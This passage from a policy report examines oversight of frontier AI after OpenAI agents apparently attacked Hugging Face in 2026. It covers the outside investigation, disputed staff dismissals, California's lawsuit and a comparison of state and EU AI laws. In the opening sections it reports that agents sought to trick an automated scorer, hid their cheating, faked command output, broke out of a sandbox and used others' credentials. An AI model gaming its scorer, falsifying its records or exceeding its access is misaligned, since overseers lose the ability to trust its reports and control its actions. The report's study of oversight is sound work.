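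Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, explained in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some also tried to hide their cheating. Agents had faked the output of their own commands in more than 7% of the investigators' roughly 1,300 transcripts. The cases the investigators saw were easy to spot, and agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But overseers rely on such records to reconstruct what a model did, so even clumsy tampering should worry them.

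The investigation was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt listed other subjects the agreement excluded, including how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their work did not include checking its claims.

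Their findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did during one week, but not of the human decisions of May and June or of who approved the restart. For those, the public has mainly OpenAI's own account, which is probably more believable because it is often unflattering to the company.

Blumenthal objected to OpenAI's control over the terms, citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated them. Greenblatt called the access to staff and to the agents' raw reasoning "an excellent precedent". These views are compatible. Few companies let outsiders read this much about an embarrassing failure, but OpenAI, the company under investigation, still chose which week they could study.

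The SSC could have hired METR itself, asked about the earlier warnings, and received the answers directly instead of waiting for a briefing from the managers whose decisions were in question.

According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman publicly committed on 12 September to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". An evaluator already working inside OpenAI in May might have noticed the message board, or heard about it from people who had, without waiting for a crisis and a contract. But employees see only what their managers let them see, and the company can dismiss them. Evaluators would be more secure if OpenAI needed the SSC's consent to end their access.

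### Three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and studied ways to keep models' reasoning readable to the people who monitor them. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

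OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information. Its 9 October statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also described a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

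Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but never in writing, that it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. In their letter, the three said that the executive had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she had reported opening a sensitive message within minutes of doing so. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

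Korbak's account and OpenAI's may describe the same conduct. If he sent METR something that a policy told him to keep inside the company, OpenAI could call that mishandling information even if he saw it as doing his job. The dispute would then be about what the rules allowed. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but according to the letter, the company was developing policies for the investigation "in real time". Both could be true if OpenAI had clear general rules on confidentiality but had not worked out how they applied to outside investigators. Nobody can judge this without seeing the policies and the messages.

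The researchers also denied giving The Information the material for its 1 September article about Astra's design, which had raised fears that the model would be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get several companies to limit such designs. This gives them a plausible reason not to have leaked the material, but outsiders have only their word. They had also heard that colleagues were repeating an allegation about a board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised the allegation with them. OpenAI's previous directors drew similar criticism in 2023 for dismissing Altman without first hearing his side.

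On 8 October, the researchers published their letter to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to outside auditors, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to spell out how employees may work with safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back. They mainly feared that the dismissals would frighten former colleagues into silence or give OpenAI an excuse to restrict METR.

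OpenAI, rather than the SSC, replied publicly the next day. The SSC is better placed than any outsider to settle the dispute because it can read personnel files and private messages in confidence. It also has a direct interest, since two of the three researchers had worked on an investigation that OpenAI says the committee was overseeing. The SSC could review the evidence and publish a one-sentence finding on whether Korbak lost his job for something he told METR. If OpenAI's account is right, that finding would help the company.

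### Why directors need employees who can speak

Directors rarely discover a technical problem themselves. OpenAI's board relied on two of Altman's subordinates in 2023, and ordinary staff were the first to see agents using the message board in May 2026. If such people talk only to their managers, a board hears about a problem only when the managers recognise it and pass it on.

Fear can quickly weaken this source of information. If five employees notice a danger and each independently has a 30% chance of telling the board, the board has about an 83% chance of hearing from at least one of them (1 − 0.7⁵). If a colleague's dismissal cuts each person's chance to 10%, the board's chance falls to about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). These figures are invented, and in practice employees influence one another's decisions, so a frightened team might report nothing.

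In May, the problem seems to have been that staff did not understand what they had seen, or that nobody passed it to the right people. There is no evidence that fear kept anyone quiet. OpenAI's employees were not generally timid before October either. According to the letter, 394 of them had signed a petition about pacing the development of frontier AI. But the dismissals could discourage future reports even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because employees who don't know what the three researchers did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

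OpenAI has a fair argument for strict confidentiality. A careless message could reveal an unrepaired security flaw or help a rival copy a model, and no company can let each researcher decide alone what outsiders should see. But OpenAI should probably treat overseers differently from everyone else. It could keep tight rules on talking to journalists and competitors while promising not to dismiss anyone for giving information about a danger to the SSC or an evaluator the SSC has approved.

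### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. No court has yet tested these allegations.

Bonta's case rests on two general laws. The first is California's ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which he alleges OpenAI broke by falsely assuring people that it tested its models under strict control and constant monitoring. The second lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning a danger or interference that affects a whole community. Bonta wants the court to forbid the alleged conduct, impose financial penalties and order OpenAI to remove the danger.

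Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets in similar ways, including foreign government health databases. He says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by refusing to detail every incident it knew about and by answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

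Bonta attributes the figure of 80 to OpenAI, but the introduction to his complaint does not define "loss of control", which could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden website to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI may also have found many of the incidents only when it searched old records after July. On 28 July it said it had found nothing else as severe, although it acknowledged a small number of cases in which models had used other people's exposed credentials. That statement could be accurate even if the total is above 80.

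The timing of those discoveries is important for judging the SSC. Its directors might be excused for not hearing about one strange event in May. But if managers knew of dozens of such events before the attack and did not tell the committee, its reporting arrangements had failed. If managers did tell the committee, it would have to explain why the tests continued.

OpenAI had set out much of its side before Bonta sued. In August it said that it had tested the environment beforehand, that the agents had exploited flaws nobody knew about, and that the attack came from a rare combination of events. It also pointed to its public reports, the outside investigation and the costly pause in training. Bonta dismisses the company's statements as self-serving, but they may help his case because OpenAI has admitted that it missed warnings and left its monitors off. Those admissions do not prove that it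 deceived anyone, and OpenAI may be able to argue that its new controls leave less for a court to order.

Bonta did not have to show that any director put profit before safety, which would be central to a claim under the restructuring agreements. But he sued the foundation whose committee oversees OpenAI's safety, so lawyers will probably advise the SSC's members to say even less in public while the case continues. If it goes to trial, they may have to testify about what they knew and when, as Musk's lawsuit brought out Kolter's account of the two requests for delay.

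## Formal regulation compared with board oversight

California has had a law specifically for frontier AI developers since January 2026. But its attorney general relied on older laws about business practices and public nuisance when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The newer law mainly governs what developers publish and report, and it probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the four regimes that expressly allows an authority to take a dangerous model off the market.

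### What the four laws require

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a safety framework. They must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved.

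SB 53 also covers some of what happens before release. A large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. It must also send summaries of any assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

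California, New York and Illinois use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident as 72 hours; California's is 15 days. Illinois also requires a yearly audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, Latham & Watkins (2026) reports. Private citizens cannot sue under the Illinois law, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

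The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies that offer such models in Europe must test them, protect them from theft, reduce their risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. As Stelling and colleagues explain, companies can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's code of practice. Signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria.

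| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same template, same revenue threshold | Large frontier developers, same template | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
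| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Outside checks | Developer discloses any it used | No compulsory audit | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |

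### Who can stop a model

SB 53 does not let any official block a release or a training run, and neither do the New York and Illinois laws, which share its template. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and only in court after a violation. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can block a release, which no state official can do under these laws. A state can still sue for a court order under its general laws, as California has done.

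Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. It can also examine the model first. This is the closest any of the four regimes comes to a public version of the SSC's power. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has no clear authority to stop a training run or a prototype like the one behind the July attack.

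The American fines are small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, just enough to count as a large developer, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a figure chosen only for illustration, would take in that much in 26 minutes. The largest European fine for the larger company would be $600 million, enough that its directors would discuss it. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum fine of $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

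California caps fines at $1 million per violation. Repeated failures could cost a developer more, and a developer that loses in court may also lose customers. But if a delay would cost it more than $1 million a day, the fine alone gives it little reason to wait.

### Why the July attack fell outside the reporting rules

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and loss of control of a model that causes injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, when this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

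OpenAI's agents hurt nobody. The fourth category comes closest to applying, since some of the agents tried to hide their cheating, but California would have to show that this concealment made a catastrophe materially more likely. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack triggered no disclosure rule. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, treat it as evidence that developers need stronger duties to share information.

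European law does not fit the attack much better. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added rules for models. It considers only the property clause a plausible fit for the attack.

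A regulator that relied on compulsory reports might have learned of the attack when everyone else did. The SSC could have required earlier warning by changing a company rule, without having to define "incident" in a way that suits every developer.

### Boards and regulators on the five conditions

A public authority has to meet the same five conditions as a board.

| Condition | Expert boards | State authorities | European Commission |
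|---|---|---|---|
| Informed in time | Can see evidence before release, mostly from managers | Mostly at release or after harm | Receives frameworks and reports, and can demand access |
| Understands | Can recruit specialists, usually part-time | Depends on hiring | Has an AI Office and can appoint outside experts |
| Has authority | Ranges from advice to halting a release | Can seek fines afterwards | Can restrict or recall a model on the market |
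| Chooses to act | Members may defer to the company | No stake in the company, but exposed to politics | No stake in the company, but exposed to politics |
| Decision holds | Staff, investors or founders may undo it | A court can enforce it | Binding, subject to appeal |

The last row is the best argument for regulation. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to move to Microsoft, but a law would have applied to Microsoft too. A law also addresses the worry that a cautious developer will lose the market to a rival, at least among the companies it covers.

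Boards do better, or could, in the first two rows. Their members can ask for a test result the same day, before anyone has decided whether it meets a statutory definition. The cases at OpenAI suggest that directors often don't get that information, but SB 53 helps somewhat. It requires large developers to let employees who work on these risks report dangers anonymously, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If such an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

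This protection in SB 53 covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues with power to investigate, but not to third-party evaluators such as METR. This limit is relevant to OpenAI's October dismissals because the provision would not have protected Tomek Korbak for anything he told METR.

### OpenAI's two safety frameworks

SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so it matters which document counts as the framework. OpenAI has two, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on 28 May 2026 to meet its duties in California and Europe. When it announced the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older one "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law.

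Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's newer, enforceable *Frontier Governance Framework* a "watered-down" version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It compares the two texts in a table and lists four things that got weaker: the promise to stop developing a critically dangerous model, the use of outside testers, the role of the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the coverage of models that OpenAI uses only internally.

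| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control |
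| Most dangerous level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit halt to development; no release if the risk is unacceptable |
| Internal models | Covers significant internal agents, and development at the critical level | Covers internal use "in some cases" |
| Outside testers | OpenAI will use them if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input |
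| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses dangers and safeguards; leaders decide | Gives recommendations; refers to the older framework for details |

The coalition is right that the newer document omits the halt. Both documents describe, in almost the same words, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Such a model triggers a halt to development in the older document, but the newer one only classifies it as "Tier 3". OpenAI thought its model Astra might have reached this level, so the omission could have mattered within three months of publication. The older promise is less firm than it sounds, though, because OpenAI can end the halt by specifying new safeguards.

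The coalition is also right that the newer framework covers less internal work. It applies to some internal models, but only for risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". That phrase might cover agents that escape a test environment, so California could at least argue that the framework covered the July prototype.

On the other two points, the gap is narrower than the coalition suggests. Even under the older framework, OpenAI decides whether a release needs outside testing. The Safety Advisory Group has more clearly defined responsibilities under that framework, but OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and can make decisions without it.

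The coalition's list omits ways in which the newer document is stricter. The newer document covers much smaller disasters, as well as manipulation and loss of control, although OpenAI describes much of its approach to those last two risks as exploratory. It also lacks the older framework's clause allowing OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. That clause requires OpenAI to admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. "Watered-down" is therefore a fair description of the newer document when compared with the older one's strongest promises, but too harsh for the document as a whole.

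SB 53 encourages vague promises because a developer risks a fine if it writes "we will halt" and then carries on, but can hardly violate a statement like "we may consult experts". The law requires a framework to address ten subjects but sets almost no minimum standards for them. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they graded used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development.

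Some of OpenAI's firmer wording would still be hard to enforce. The newer framework states that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning models run in isolation with limited outside connections. OpenAI published the framework two days after its agents first reached the internet through a compromised server. California might call that access a violation, but OpenAI could reply that the restrictions existed and the agents broke through them.

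The law still partly covers the older framework, because SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But the framework may promise too little for this to matter. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considered it clearer than the previous version but not "much of a commitment", because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

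### The case against regulation

Laws change slowly, even when legislators are keen. SB 53 took almost nine months to pass. California's technology department must review the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature. By contrast, Axios reported several changes to OpenAI's safety practices about five weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Companies can act even sooner, and a board with the right powers can require them to do so.

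Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that regulators have also picked the wrong thing to measure. Thresholds based on a model's characteristics go out of date as the frontier moves, and many missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training at the end. He expects any capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so a model could soon do what worried legislators while using less computing power than the law's threshold. He would instead regulate the company, including its internal models and research practices.

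SB 53 counts the computing power used in later training, and its revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heaviest duties. Neither the law nor a board at OpenAI would help with a small company that builds something dangerous at low cost.

Regulators also need people who can tell an alarming test result from a harmless one, and most of those people work for developers. California has developers report AI safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, which is known mainly for responding to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. A state that can't hire specialists may have to ask the companies to explain their own reports.

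Political influence can weaken rules or turn them against competitors. Lawmakers cut SB 53's fine by 90% before passing it, and a weak federal law could still override the act. Compliance costs can also protect large companies from smaller ones. These are good reasons to distrust any single regulator, but OpenAI's directors face pressure too.

Detailed rules can also lock in bad methods. Most safety frameworks scored poorly in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, so a law based on current industry practice would set a weak standard. SB 53 avoids this by letting companies write and revise their own frameworks, but that also means it can't require those frameworks to be good.

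### OpenAI's change of position

In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) sent the state a letter asking readers to imagine the Space Race if regulation had burdened California's aerospace industry. On 21 August 2026, it asked the state to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted developers to monitor "frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", including attempts to get past another company's security. The July attack closely fits that description. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants a national law with a mechanism for pausing development.

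Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who suspected that the request would hinder competitors and improve OpenAI's image after the attack. A good rule could also have both effects. OpenAI was already expanding its own monitoring, so the duty would burden it less than it would burden a rival that had none, but the public would benefit if that rival had to start monitoring. The better test is whether OpenAI supports rules that would restrict it in ways it hasn't already chosen, such as a rule allowing a public authority to order a pause.

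In June, OpenAI set out a federal plan it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). OpenAI has said that a common standard should not mean "freezing safety requirements in place" (quoted in CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*). Whether a federal law would let states go further matters because the states have acted first so far.

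Nair (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed four more California bills on 9 September, including one on independent assessments of AI and one on standards for auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed those two the same day, so the endorsement probably had little effect on their passage.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Ball proposes a compromise between company boards and a central regulator. The government would authorise and supervise several private bodies that set standards for frontier developers and check compliance. Joining one would be voluntary, but developers that joined would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The bodies would compete on cost, methods and technical standards.

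A private body could pay specialists more than a state agency can and revise its standards without waiting for a legislature. Unlike an internal board, it would oversee several companies and could pass on what it learned from one company's failure to the others. Ball also points out that competitors who share safety information directly may face antitrust problems, which an intermediary could help them avoid.

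Developers might pick the most lenient body. Ball anticipates this "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, but these depend on a government that understands the technology well enough to notice falling standards, which is part of the staffing problem he wants to avoid. Victims of misuse would also lose a way to claim compensation, and the developers most in need of supervision could choose not to take part.

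Because membership is voluntary, a private body can't demand more of developers than its protection is worth to them. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of losing a $2 billion lawsuit over customers' misuse. Protection from that lawsuit is worth about $20 million a year. If the body asks for a delay that would cost $100 million, the developer does better by leaving, unless it cares about its reputation or the danger itself. The scheme would be weakest when a release was worth a lot of money, which is also when company boards have struggled.

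California adopted a version of the idea when Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier legislative analysis, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), lists the bill's source as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal. The law sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. Nair describes the assessments as mandatory, but the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. SB 813's companion, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reports.

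### Compulsory audits and duties for directors

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has followed its own framework. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft of California's bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

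An audit would give directors the second source of information that OpenAI's boards have lacked. However, an auditor can certify full compliance with a weak framework, so the audit's value depends on what the framework requires. If OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* in Illinois too, the auditor will check whether OpenAI kept its legally required promises, but not whether it halted development as the *Preparedness Framework* requires.

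Yearly audits are also slow. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet 46 days before they attacked Hugging Face. A one-day inspection on a random day of the year would have had about a one-in-eight chance of falling within that period. Auditors also read old records, so they might have found the problem later. To prevent such attacks, though, a developer needs continuous monitoring and somebody with the power to act on it.

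The law could make audits more useful to boards by controlling who hires the auditor, since managers have an incentive to choose an undemanding one. American securities law already makes the board's audit committee responsible for appointing a listed company's financial auditor. Legislators could give a developer's safety committee the same responsibility for safety audits, along with the right to set extra questions and receive the full report. Combined with the board-level AI safety committees that Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require, this would give directors a legal duty to look for problems and a way to find them.

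Such duties need careful drafting, as the existing ones show. Under SB 53, employees' warnings go to the developer's own officers and directors, but the SSC belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a separate organisation. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, should still receive them, because the restructuring agreements entitle him to what the company regularly sends its directors. In Europe, OpenAI has assigned oversight of systemic risk to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models there. The SSC can halt a release, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* gives it no specific task except seeing material changes to the document. Legislators who want directors to answer for safety will have to specify a board with authority over the research, or developers can nominate a board that lacks it.
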